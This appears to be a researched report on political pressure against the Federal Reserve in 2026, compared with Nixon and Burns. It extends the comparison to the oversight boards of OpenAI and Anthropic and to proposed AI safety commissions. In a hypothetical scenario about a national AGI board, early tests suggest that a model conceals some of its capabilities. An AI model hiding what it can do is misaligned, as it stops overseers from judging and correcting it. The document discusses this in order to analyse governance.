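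If Trump could replace Cook, his appointees would hold four of the seven seats on the Board. That majority could also dismiss Reserve Bank presidents.

Cook called the accusation "a manufactured pretext" and said Trump wanted her out because she would not give in to pressure over interest rates. The government's lawyer, Solicitor General D. John Sauer, told the Supreme Court in January 2026 that the mortgage applications were evidence of "gross negligence at best" and gave Trump a reason to fire her. He also argued that courts should not review the president's decision and that Cook had no right to a hearing.

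Together, Sauer's arguments would have left little of the for-cause rule. A president would have to state a reason for removing a governor, but the governor could not answer it beforehand and no judge could review it afterwards. Any past mistake in the governor's paperwork might then be enough.

### The two rulings of 29 June 2026

The Supreme Court decided Cook's case on the same day as a broader one, *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. He gave no cause, although a federal law required one. A 1935 decision, *Humphrey's Executor*, had allowed Congress to protect members of such commissions from being fired without cause.

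The court's six conservative justices overturned *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that protection from removal was "contrary to the separation of powers enshrined in the Constitution." The reasoning extends to agencies such as the National Labor Relations Board and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, where Trump had also fired board members. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling could lead to "submission, instability, and even oppression."

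The court exempted the Fed, voting 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* to keep Cook in office while her lawsuit continued. Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the three liberal justices. Roberts wrote that the government's position would let a president remove a governor "at any time, for any reason, without any notice before," and with no court review afterwards, which would reduce for-cause protection to "little more than at-will employment."

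The ruling protected Cook's right to know the charges and answer them. It did not decide whether a president has cause to remove a governor over the kind of conduct she was accused of, which was private and came before she took office. In a footnote, the court suggested that Trump could try again if he gave her adequate notice and a chance to respond.

The two decisions leave the Fed with stronger protection than other agencies but a narrower legal basis for it. Before June 2026, the Fed's for-cause rule was one of many such rules supported by a unanimous precedent. It is now an exception to a constitutional principle, and Cook kept her seat by one vote.

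### The second attempt against Cook

The administration acted on the footnote's suggestion within weeks. In August the White House told Cook that Trump was considering firing her, according to CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*. On 9 October the White House announced a "committee of inquiry" to hear the charges. The Pulse of NH's *Trump announces committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* lists its members as Kevin Hassett, Trump's top economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, who chairs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, the acting head of the Office of Government Ethics. They were to question Cook at the White House on 5 November in a closed hearing of at most four hours, then advise Trump on whether there was cause to remove her.

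Cook's lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased." They said she would be at meetings in Europe on the hearing date and could not appear until after the Fed's meeting of 8–9 December. According to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026), the White House then set the hearing for 14 December. It also warned Cook that the committee might "draw adverse inferences" if she stayed away. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reported that her lawyers declined on her behalf on 17 November, calling the panel a façade for a decision Trump had already made.

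The make-up of the committee supports the lawyers' complaint, because its members work for the administration and report to Trump, who accused Cook and has already tried to fire her. But staying away is also risky for Cook. The Supreme Court asked for her to have an opportunity to respond, and the government can now say that she had one and turned it down. If Trump fires her again, the courts will have to decide whether a hearing of this kind is enough, and they may finally have to define "cause".

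### The calls to Kevin Warsh

Warsh took the oath on 22 May 2026. At the ceremony Trump told him to be "totally independent" and added, "Don't look at me, don't look at anybody." Warsh had told senators in April that the Fed's independence was "up to the Fed" and that elected officials did not threaten it by stating their views on interest rates.

On 5 August the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump had called Warsh repeatedly since he became chairman. Its sources said Trump would call several times within a few days, then not call for a longer period. Trump, who often bypasses official channels by using his personal mobile phone, asked Warsh about topics including the economic effects of the war in Iran and of artificial intelligence. He described Warsh to allies as a valued outside adviser. One person familiar with the calls said Trump had not brought up interest rates since the Senate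 confirmed Warsh.

The administration gave conflicting accounts. Hassett said Trump and Warsh discussed the economy "all the time." Trump said he had spoken to Warsh only "one time briefly," according to Bloomberg's *Trump Downplays Talks With Warsh Amid Fed Independence Doubts* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said the two had spoken several times and that Trump had asked for Warsh's forecasts. Asking for forecasts is close to asking about rates, since the Fed sets rates based on where it expects inflation and jobs to go.

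Warsh would not say whether he and Trump had talked. When a reporter asked at his first press conference in June, he answered, "I don't have anything for you," and he repeated the phrase at a Senate hearing in July. He told senators that Trump had not tried to influence monetary policy "before I raised my right hand," but his answer did not cover the weeks after he was sworn in.

Four Democratic senators, Chris Van Hollen, Jack Reed, Angela Alsobrooks and Elizabeth Warren, wrote to Warsh on 19 August (Office of Senator Van Hollen, 2026). They accepted that a chairman may occasionally discuss the economy with the president, but objected to frequent, undisclosed conversations. They asked Warsh to confirm in writing that he had had no contact with Trump since taking office, or to correct his published calendars and describe what the two men had discussed.

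The calendars are the main public record of such contacts. Powell's listed his telephone calls with Trump, and the senators pointed to one in May 2019 that lasted from 4:42 to 4:47 p.m. and seemed to be unscheduled. The Fed's website now specifies that the calendars include scheduled interactions, according to International Business Times' *Trump Claims he Discussed Interest Rates With Fed Chair* (2026). Unscheduled calls from a president may therefore be missing. Warsh's calendars for May to September list meetings with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others but no contact with Trump, so counting contacts from them, as Drechsel did for Trump's first term, would find none.

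Van Hollen's office told the Washington Post that Warsh had still not replied to the senators by November. Raw Story's *Mystery swirls over Trump's secret calls with Fed chair* (2026) summarises the Post's report.

### The rate increase of September

The FOMC left interest rates unchanged at Warsh's first two meetings as chairman, in June and July, although some policymakers already wanted to raise them because of inflation. On 16 September it voted unanimously to raise the federal funds rate by a quarter of a point, to a range of 3.75 to 4 percent, the first increase in three years. White House officials had spent much of that week publicly urging the Fed to hold rates steady, according to The Straits Times' *Trump lashes out at Fed after Warsh backs rate hike*.

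Trump demanded lower rates on social media the same day. He blamed the other policymakers rather than Warsh, saying they were raising rates to hurt him, though IANS's *Trump backs Kevin Warsh, accuses Fed of political bias* notes that he offered no evidence. He told reporters that he had spoken to Warsh and recalled saying, "You might as well vote with the board because it's not going to matter." Asked whether he had tried to sway Warsh's vote, Trump said he had told him to do what he wanted.

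Until then, no one had shown that Trump and Warsh talked about interest rates. Now the president had said they did, and a senior White House official told the Wall Street Journal that Trump had called Warsh in the days before the meeting. The official said the call began as a friendly chat and later turned to the rate increase both men expected. Warsh declined to discuss it.

Everything known about the content of the call comes from Trump's side, and his version suits him because it makes a decision he could not stop look like one he had allowed. The economist Michael Strain, who works at the American Enterprise Institute, thought Trump was trying to save face, and he called the idea that Warsh was not leading his own committee "both outrageous and false." Warsh defended the increase at his press conference, saying that inflation "is too high and has been for too long," which suggests that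 his colleagues had not outvoted him.

If Trump quoted himself correctly, he advised Warsh, the Fed chairman, on how to vote a few days before a decision. Burns's call to Nixon in December 1971 also came days before an FOMC meeting, but Burns was pushing his committee towards what the president wanted. Trump advised Warsh to go along with a committee that was about to do the opposite of what he wanted.

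### From October to December

The next meeting was more awkward for Warsh because it came six days before the midterm elections. A senior official had told the Wall Street Journal that Trump and his advisers might turn on Warsh if the Fed raised rates again in October. On 28 October, the FOMC left rates unchanged.

The timing is weak evidence that the warning worked. Sixteen of the 18 policymakers who submitted projections in September had expected at least one more increase by the end of the year, and an increase at the December meeting would still have met that expectation. An increase in late October would also have come far too late to affect jobs or prices by election day, when the Republicans lost control of Congress. It could have produced bad headlines, though, and the Fed may have waited partly to avoid them.

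On 3 December Trump said Warsh had phoned him that morning "just to say hello" and told him the economy was the best in a hundred years. The call came the day before the monthly jobs report and five days before the next FOMC meeting. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026), it was not clear whether the two had discussed the coming decision, and the Fed had no immediate comment. Trump joked that Warsh would now say rates had to go up, then said, "No, now we should lower interest rates."

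Investors and economists expected the Fed to raise rates again on 8–9 December. The Fed aims for 2 percent inflation, but prices excluding food and energy had risen 3.3 percent in the year to September, the fastest pace in three years. If Trump reported the call accurately, Warsh may have been preparing him for bad news. Burns also used private calls to keep a president content, and those calls became harder to separate from promises about policy.

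### The methods of 1971 and 2026

| Method | Nixon, 1970–1972 | Trump, 2025–2026 | What the law did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a governor | Discussed other jobs that might tempt Andrew Brimmer to leave | Tried to fire Cook, then began a second attempt | Stopped the first attempt, but allowed another after notice and a hearing |
| Criminal investigation | No record of one against Burns | Justice Department subpoenas over Powell's testimony | A judge threw out the subpoenas |
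| Gaining a majority on the Board | Newspaper reports of a plan to double its size | Tried to take Cook's seat and pressed Powell to leave his | Enlarging the Board would have needed Congress; Cook and Powell kept their seats |
| Choosing a friendly chairman | Burns, an old friend | Warsh, whom Trump had known for years | Allowed it, with Senate confirmation |
| Attacks in the press | Anonymous and partly false stories | Open attacks in posts and interviews | Did not reach it |
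| Private calls and meetings | Frequent, in person and by telephone | Repeated calls, none on Warsh's calendars | Did not reach it |

Trump used formal powers against the Fed that Nixon did not use, and courts could stop these methods because a plaintiff can challenge an act such as a letter of dismissal or a subpoena. A judge has nothing to overturn when the pressure comes in a telephone call, and the person who received the call may not want to complain.

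The Court wrote that both the appearance and the fact of independence are key to the Fed's design. By that standard, undisclosed calls between Trump and Warsh can weaken the Fed even when they talk only about Iran. But the case was about dismissal, and the ruling did not require Warsh to disclose anything.

### The case that independence has held

The best evidence that the Fed remained independent is that it raised interest rates seven weeks before an election, against the president's public demands, and that the chairman he had chosen voted for the increase. Trump also failed to remove Cook or Powell. His own complaints suggest that the Fed was independent, too. In August he said that if the decision were up to Warsh alone "it would be different," but that Warsh "has got a board."

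Some people think closer contact between the president and the Fed chairman could help. Critics of Powell argue that his detachment made the quarrel with Trump worse, and that a chairman who listened could have won goodwill without conceding anything on policy. Greenspan cultivated presidents and their advisers under four administrations and still set rates as he thought necessary, even when it ended his friendship with George H. W. Bush. Warsh has described independence as something to practise rather than proclaim, and his record also gives some reason for confidence, since he warned against low rates as early as the 2008 financial crisis.

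Ellen Meade, a former Fed adviser who now teaches at Duke University, accepts part of this argument. She thinks a chairman may have to warn the White House of unwelcome decisions, and she doubts that Warsh could do the job as Powell did. But she thinks asking the president to approve a decision, rather than telling him about it, would compromise the Fed. She also warns that letting Trump believe the committee forced the increase on Warsh could encourage him to remove more of its members. Some people at the Fed already fear the White House will use a coming report on the failure of Silicon Valley Bank as grounds to fire Governor Michael Barr, who used to oversee bank supervision.

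The September increase was also fairly easy to defend, because inflation was well above target and the whole committee agreed. The Fed under Burns gave way in the winter of 1971–72, when a reasonable economist could have argued for easier money. Warsh has not yet had to make such a close decision while Trump was calling him.

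## Could an AGI board be weakened in the same way?

The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic have boards that, like the Fed, may have to make decisions that a powerful person dislikes. Both companies want to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work as well as people can. An AGI board has authority over an organisation that builds AGI, including the power to stop work or remove the organisation's head. The Federal Reserve Act protects the Fed, whereas these boards are private and rely on corporate charters and contracts for protection.

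### The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit business in 2019. Its mission, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Until 2025 the nonprofit's board controlled the business and could dismiss its chief executive. The directors chose their own successors, and investors had no vote in the choice. On paper, the directors had more freedom than Burns, who owed his seat and his chairmanship to a president.

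In October 2025 OpenAI finished a restructuring after nearly a year of negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit), and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the Group, can replace them at any time, and keeps a Safety and Security Committee that oversees the whole company. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), by a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's first restructuring plan, adds that the committee can halt the release of a model. On safety decisions the Group's directors must consider only the mission.

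The new structure has two weak points. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, the coalition's earlier assessment, notes that only the Foundation can appoint the Group's directors but that its right to remove them is not exclusive. The two boards also share members. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sits on the Foundation's board, and two business leaders recruited by the Foundation, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards at once. By contrast, the safety researcher Paul Christiano sits on the Foundation's board and safety committee but is only a non-voting observer on the Group's board.

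Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave oversight powers to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect some of the company's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan under which the Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees choose later ones. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. In July 2026 they appointed Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed from 2006 to 2014.

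Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, itself. It would have to act through the directors it elects, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Anthropic's seven founders hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's close reading of the company's autumn 2026 prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. An older critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that stockholders could apparently do so and that the company had not published the details.

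According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the founders' share lapses after a 450-day transition, which begins if the entity holding the share has fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row. The Trust would then be the most powerful body in the company. Until then, it may have more authority on paper than in practice, like the Fed before 1951.

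| | OpenAI's nonprofit board before 2025 | OpenAI Foundation since 2025 | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the chief executive | Directly | Through the Group's directors | Through the directors it elects |
| Stopping a model | By its control of the business | Its safety committee can halt a release | Through the directors it elects |
| Who else has a say | No investor had a vote | Others can also remove the Group's directors | Founders and employees together can overrule it |

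### Who wants a Fed for AI

Hardly anyone has proposed an AI board modelled on the Fed. The clearest case is Fred Lumiere's *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* (2026), a private draft for Congress. It proposes a Federal AI Safety Commission that would certify the most advanced models before their release and be "structurally protected from political manipulation." The commission would have seven members confirmed by the Senate, staggered fourteen-year terms, removal only for cause, and its own income from fees on AI developers. The members would elect their chair, which Lumiere calls a deliberate step beyond the Fed's independence.

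Fourteen-year terms would not keep a single president from filling a majority of the seats, although Lumiere writes that they would. The Fed has the same terms, and a president who serves eight years can fill four of its seven seats.

Other proposals borrow from other institutions. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a single national project whose board must approve the training of any model above a new threshold of computing power. Its closest analogy is the five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The law professor Cass Sunstein also starts from that commission in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), and thinks there is a good argument for making an AI agency independent "to reduce political pressures in this domain." In his column *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»* ("AI companies need 'close supervision'"), Chris Hughes takes as his model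 the Fed's bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise, rather than its Board.

The plan with the most political support in 2026 was modeled on regulation of the securities industry. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. Days later, Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan.

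### The argument from Burns

The case for worrying about such boards has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Legal protection stops a president, or anyone else, from dismissing a board member over a decision or ordering the member to change it.
2. Nixon neither dismissed Burns nor gave him an order. If anything moved Burns, it was private contact, appointments, press attacks and gratitude.
3. An AGI board would be open to the same four things.
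4. Legal protection would therefore not be enough to keep an AGI board independent.

The conclusion is modest, since it allows that legal protection helps, as it helped Burns talk back to Nixon when Paul McCracken did not dare to. Few central bank specialists would dispute the conclusion for the Fed, whose independence, according to Brookings' *Challenges to independence*, "rests on both laws and norms." The second premise depends on the disputed question of Burns's motives. The third is about AGI boards, and there is some evidence for each of its four parts.

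Anthropic expects its trustees to advise top management on critical decisions, according to NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust*, so private contact is part of the job and nobody could treat a call from Amodei to a trustee as improper. Members also know people in government. When Richard Fontaine became a trustee, Anthropic noted that he had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department. Christiano came to OpenAI's board from a government centre that tests AI models. Such experience is a good reason to appoint someone, but it also means that officials already know the members and can easily contact them privately.

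Appointments matter when someone outside the board fills its seats. Vinh Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that an AI regulator's board can lose its independence through "composition drift", a gradual change in who sits on it. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the members choose their successors. This keeps a president out of the process, but a chief executive can still suggest names to people he works with every week.

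Press attacks have begun. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a conservative opinion piece against a proposed federal AI agency, links to another article whose headline accuses Anthropic of entrusting its oversight to "globalist cronies." Anthropic's trustees can probably withstand that. The story about Burns's salary did more damage because it was more specific.

Gratitude is the hardest to document. Historians know how Burns felt about Nixon because Burns wrote it down and Nixon recorded their conversations. No comparable record exists for any AI company, so outsiders can't tell whether a trustee or director feels similarly indebted.

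### OpenAI in November 2023

The best test so far came at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 four of the nonprofit board's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave almost no details. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it three days after voting for the dismissal. Within five days of the dismissal the directors had agreed to Altman's return, and three of the four who had removed him left the board.

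The directors had acted within their powers, and neither Microsoft nor the staff could legally overturn the decision. The pressure was therefore informal, like Nixon's, but it worked much faster. It also removed three directors whom no outsider could dismiss, much as Truman's request removed Thomas McCabe from the Fed in 1951. An article in Lawfare described the episode as a sign of "the shortcomings of self-regulation."

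The OpenAI case supports the argument from Burns in that a board with full legal authority failed to make its removal of Sam Altman stick. It is weaker as an example of informal pressure, because the pressure was mostly open. Employees signed their names to a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft publicly offered to hire them. The threat had force because the board would have controlled very little without the staff. Even a director with no affection for Altman could have concluded that the mission would do better with him than without the employees. Burns had defended easing to the FOMC on similar grounds in 1970.

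Fed staff could not have done the same, because there was no rival central bank that could hire the Fed's economists and keep issuing dollars. The Burns case and the OpenAI case therefore show different weaknesses, and an AGI board in a private company could have both.

OpenAI's safety committee has since used its power with more success. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had delayed model releases. Not For Private Gain calls this "limited evidence" that the nonprofit is trying to do its job, which seems fair. A delay that management can tolerate is weak evidence of what would happen if the committee tried to cancel a model that the company's revenue depended on.

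### A president or a chief executive

Nixon was outside the Fed and had appointed its chairman. The president would be in the same position with an AGI project that the government ran or licensed. He would also have a similar motive, because the benefits of a powerful new model, such as a lead over China, would arrive while he was in office, and the harm from a badly tested one might come later or fall on someone else. ETV Bharat's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted tighter regulation, arguing that a slowdown would help Chinese firms.

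Presidents can also push the other way. Eastland and Cook write that in June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch off two of its models temporarily, and that OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the demands excessive. The export controls were a use of legal power, so they don't belong with Nixon's methods. The request to OpenAI comes closer, although a company that has just seen a competitor lose two products will suspect that a request carries a threat.

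If an AGI board sits inside a company, pressure like Nixon's is more likely to come from the chief executive, who sees the members regularly and decides which test results reach them and when. Nixon knew less economics than Burns, but a chief executive knows more about the models than the board does and would usually win an argument about them. OpenAI's chief executive sits on its board. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, a founder of the company, chairs its board of directors, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

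One large difference is that an AGI board can usually dismiss the chief executive or choose the directors who can, whereas Burns could not dismiss Nixon. This ought to give the board more power than the chief executive. But when OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, he was back as chief executive in less than a week.

A board would struggle most if the president and the chief executive wanted the same thing. The Fed prevailed in 1951 partly because Truman was politically weak. A board that angered both the White House and its own company would have to look for allies elsewhere.

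### The White House accord

At a White House lunch on 29 September 2026, executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed an agreement with President Trump, which he named the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to keep their systems from hacking into others "in unintended ways," according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Signing was voluntary, and the text seems to have no legal force.

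On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer who chaired the SEC in Trump's first term. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

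El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* points out that nothing published so far lets the force enforce the accord, although Trump presented the force as following from it. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that he had finance in mind, where the Fed and the SEC worked out risk models with the industry. He was drawing on the Fed's cooperation with banks, but he did not mention its independence from the president, which his force does not have.

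The accord gives Trump an occasion to call the companies and gives them a reason to keep him happy. Some ties are closer. Jensen Huang, who signed for Nvidia, the supplier of the chips that most AI companies train their models on, also advises Trump on AI. His dual role is a looser version of the 1971 arrangement, in which Burns ran the Fed while also sitting in on the president's budget planning. These ties show that Trump could press the companies through their chief executives without involving the boards, but they don't show that he has tried to influence a board's decision.

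### Nine members and one training run

An invented example shows how the methods of 1971 could work together. Suppose a national AGI project has a board of nine. The president appoints the members to long terms and can remove them only for cause. Five votes can stop a training run, the months of computing in which developers build a new model. The current run has four months left. Early tests suggest that the model conceals some of what it can do, and six members want to stop the run. The president wants the model finished before another country has one like it.

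He begins by inviting the chair, an old friend, to dinner, and asks only that the board be sure. The chair agrees that more tests would be sensible and postpones the vote by six weeks. Nobody has changed sides, but the run continues, and the delay gives the president about a third of the time he needs.

During those weeks the White House offers one of the six an embassy. Nixon and Burns discussed a similar offer for Andrew Brimmer, who stayed at the Fed. The board member accepts, and the Senate quickly confirms a successor who favours the run. The count is now five to four for stopping.

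A newspaper then falsely reports that another of the five has taken money from a competitor. She is furious, denies it, and becomes more determined. The story about Burns's pay backfired too.

Next, unnamed officials say the president may ask Congress to enlarge the board to fifteen members. The chair takes this seriously. He tells his colleagues that he knows how the president thinks, and that if they stop this run they may never get the chance to stop another. He proposes letting it continue with weekly tests and changes his own vote, which gives the run a five-to-four majority. Another member, who dislikes split decisions on safety, then joins the majority "with considerable reluctance," as a Fed governor did in December 1971.

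| Method | Counterpart in 1970–1972 | For stopping | For continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 6 | 3 |
| Dinner with the chair | Nixon's private talks with Burns | 6 | 3 |
| Job offer and a new appointment | The posts discussed for Brimmer | 5 | 4 |
| False newspaper story | The story about Burns's salary | 5 | 4 |
| Threat to enlarge the board | The reports of a fourteen-member Board | 4 | 5 |
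| Wish for a united decision | The unanimous vote of 14 December 1971 | 3 | 6 |

The minutes would record a six-to-three decision to continue with stricter testing. The president would not have dismissed anyone or given any orders, and each member could defend their vote in good faith.

The example is contrived, since the board members respond as the story requires. If the member with the job offer had refused, the chair's change of mind would have left the count at five to four for stopping, and the outcome would have depended on whether one colleague followed him. If all nine had wanted to stop at first, the same methods would have failed, because losing three votes would still have left six. This kind of pressure works on boards that are already closely divided. Boards may often be closely divided over AGI, because the evidence of danger will usually consist of ambiguous test results.

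### Objections to the comparison

If Burns would have eased monetary policy anyway, his case is not evidence that private pressure works. But Nixon would then have got the policy he wanted by choosing Burns, and the law did not prevent that either. For an AGI board, the company's choice of the first trustees or the president's choice of the members would deserve more attention than anything said to them later. The argument's second premise would fail as stated, but a similar conclusion would still hold.

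A stronger objection is that companies differ from the state. A chief executive faces no election, so he has no deadline like Nixon's. The attorneys general can hold OpenAI to the terms of its restructuring. Most importantly, the Fed has no competitors. If it raises interest rates, nobody else can issue dollars at a lower rate, whereas if Anthropic's trustees forced the company to stop a training run, OpenAI and Google could continue theirs. According to thezvi, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its models come to improve themselves, and that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. A board that hears this every quarter may give way without anyone pressuring it in private. Burns's case is a poor guide to that sort of pressure. It fits a government project, or a regulator with authority over every company, much better than it fits the boards that exist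 now.

The last objection is that an isolated board would decide badly. Members can't judge a model without talking to the people who built it, and only the government may know how far a foreign rival has got. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* tries to narrow the problem by confining its board to technical safety and leaving strategic decisions to others. Members could then tell a president who brings up China that strategy is not their responsibility. That would not help much if the disagreement were about the safety tests themselves, and the conversations members need in order to judge a model can also wear them down. Hughes, who wants examiners inside the AI companies, concedes that the firms can put pressure on them and that their assessments of risk may suffer.

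### A new government board after *Trump v. Slaughter*

A new American board might not even have the protection from removal that Burns had. Lumiere's draft, finished in April 2026, relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, which the Supreme Court overturned in *Trump v. Slaughter* two months later. He had written that his commission would need a constitutional amendment if that happened. Sunstein, writing after the ruling, thinks it "unlikely (but not impossible)" that Congress could create an independent AI commission.

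A board that licensed or halted training runs would probably be exercising executive power, so the ruling would cover its members. They would not share the Fed's exemption unless the Court extended it to a body with no history as a central bank. This is an inference, since no such board exists and no court has considered one. The ruling does not cover private bodies such as Anthropic's Trust. One proposal in Lawfare tries to use that difference by creating a self-regulatory organisation whose board members only the board itself could remove.

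If the inference is right, a president who disliked a decision to stop a training run could dismiss the members who voted for it, and would have little need for informal pressure such as dinners or embassy posts. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. Sunstein suggests a weaker substitute for the missing law, a public promise by the president to remove members only for cause, but admits that nobody could enforce it.

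## Which safeguards work against informal pressure?

Nobody could hold a president to the promise Sunstein suggests, but governments have tried firmer rules. Some aim to prevent informal pressure by limiting who may contact a decision-maker or by reducing what a president can offer or threaten. Others require officials to publish logs or minutes, which mostly reveal the pressure later. The winter of 1971–72 is a good test for these rules because so much evidence has since come out about what Nixon and Burns did.

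### Limits on who may speak to whom

The US Justice Department has the longest experience with contact limits. After Watergate, many Americans suspected that politics decided some prosecutions, and in 1979 Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti issued the first written policy on contacts with the White House. Every administration since Jimmy Carter's has had one, according to Executive Functions' *The White House Counsel and the Adams Affair*, an essay by two former government lawyers.

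Under the version of its White House contacts policy that the Department of Justice (2021) adopted under President Biden, only the attorney general or deputy attorney general may make first contact about a criminal case with the White House, where only the president, vice president, White House counsel and deputy counsels may do so. These officials may let subordinates handle later conversations but must monitor those conversations. An employee who gets a call outside these channels must pass it to the right office at once. The Biden White House (2021) had matching rules that sent most first contacts through its counsel's office.

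A similar rule for the Fed would have closed the back channel through John Ehrlichman and ended George Shultz's meetings with Burns about the money supply. It would not have stopped Nixon, who held the most important taped conversations with Burns, because the policy exempts the president.

The policy also would not have protected Burns. It shields ordinary prosecutors by sending outside contacts to the head of the department, but at the Fed the head was the man under pressure. A version for the Fed would have to require the chairman to tell his colleagues about each contact. When the committee met on 14 December 1971, its members would then have known that Burns had told the president how he meant to push them.

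The Justice Department's experience since 2025 shows how much the policy depends on the president. In Trump's first term, his White House counsel, McGahn (2017), told staff that the rules "must be strictly followed." In February 2025 a new counsel, David Warrington, wrote a memo that explicitly allows the president, the vice president and their lawyers to discuss ongoing cases with the attorney general, according to *New Rules Permit Trump, Vance To Discuss Pending Cases With DOJ*, Crime and Justice News' summary of a Washington Post report. Bob Bauer, President Obama's former counsel, called such memos "good organizational hygiene" but pointed out that breaking them has no legal consequences.

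The same month, the department ordered prosecutors to drop their case against Eric Adams, the mayor of New York. Adams's lawyer had written to Warrington to ask for a pardon, and a senior department official contacted the lawyer soon afterwards. Executive Functions describes it as plausible, though not certain, that the decision began in the White House. Trump denied asking for the case to be dropped.

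Contact limits can restrain aides, but they have done little to restrain a president who doesn't want them. By October 2025 it was unclear which rules applied. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Criminal Chief Pick Misspoke to Senate on White House Policy* (2025) reported that a nominee for a senior Justice Department post told senators the department had rescinded the Biden-era policy on White House contacts, then wrote to correct himself. The department was still following the old policy while the White House was using its own memo. In November, three senators filed a public records request for the current rules because the department had not answered their questions, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Whitehouse (2025). The following August, Attorney General Todd Blanche rejected the idea that he should act independently of the president, saying "No, I'm not going to pledge that"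 (Choi, *Blanche on whether DOJ will be independent*).

### A ban on giving and taking instructions

Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union puts duties on both central bankers and governments. It forbids the people who run the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks to "seek or take instructions" from any government or other body. Governments and EU institutions undertake "not to seek to influence" them in their work. The European Union's *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (2016) repeats the rule. The Federal Reserve Act has no equivalent.

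The ban on taking instructions would probably have changed little in 1971, because Nixon could have said that he was only giving Burns his opinion. The governments' undertaking is broader and would have covered Nixon's stern letter about the money supply, and probably his remark in February 1972 that he didn't care what Burns did in April. Nixon would then have been breaking the law as well as the custom he praised in public.

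A ban on seeking to influence central bankers, such as Article 130 of the EU treaty, mainly helps an official who wants to resist, by giving him a polite reason to end the conversation. Burns often seems to have wanted to keep talking. Article 130 also sets no penalty, and nobody can complain about a private call they don't know about. Drechsel notes that the ECB came under considerable pressure during the euro area's debt crisis, when the ban had long been in force.

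### Terms and appointments

The six members of the ECB's executive board, including its president, serve non-renewable eight-year terms. The Fed's chairman serves a four-year term that the president can renew, so he has a reason to please the president as it nears its end. Burns's first term as chairman ran until early 1974, and there is little sign that he was worried about reappointment in the winter of 1971–72. A non-renewable term might have mattered more in 1977, if it is true that he kept policy loose in the hope that Carter would reappoint him.

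Limiting central bankers to a single term doesn't stop a president from offering them a different job. Nixon offered Burns the job of Treasury secretary, and the two men later discussed an ambassadorship for Andrew Brimmer. ECB executive board members need special permission to take another job while they serve, but the statute does not bar them from government posts afterwards. A waiting period of a few years before taking such posts would have ruled out both jobs.

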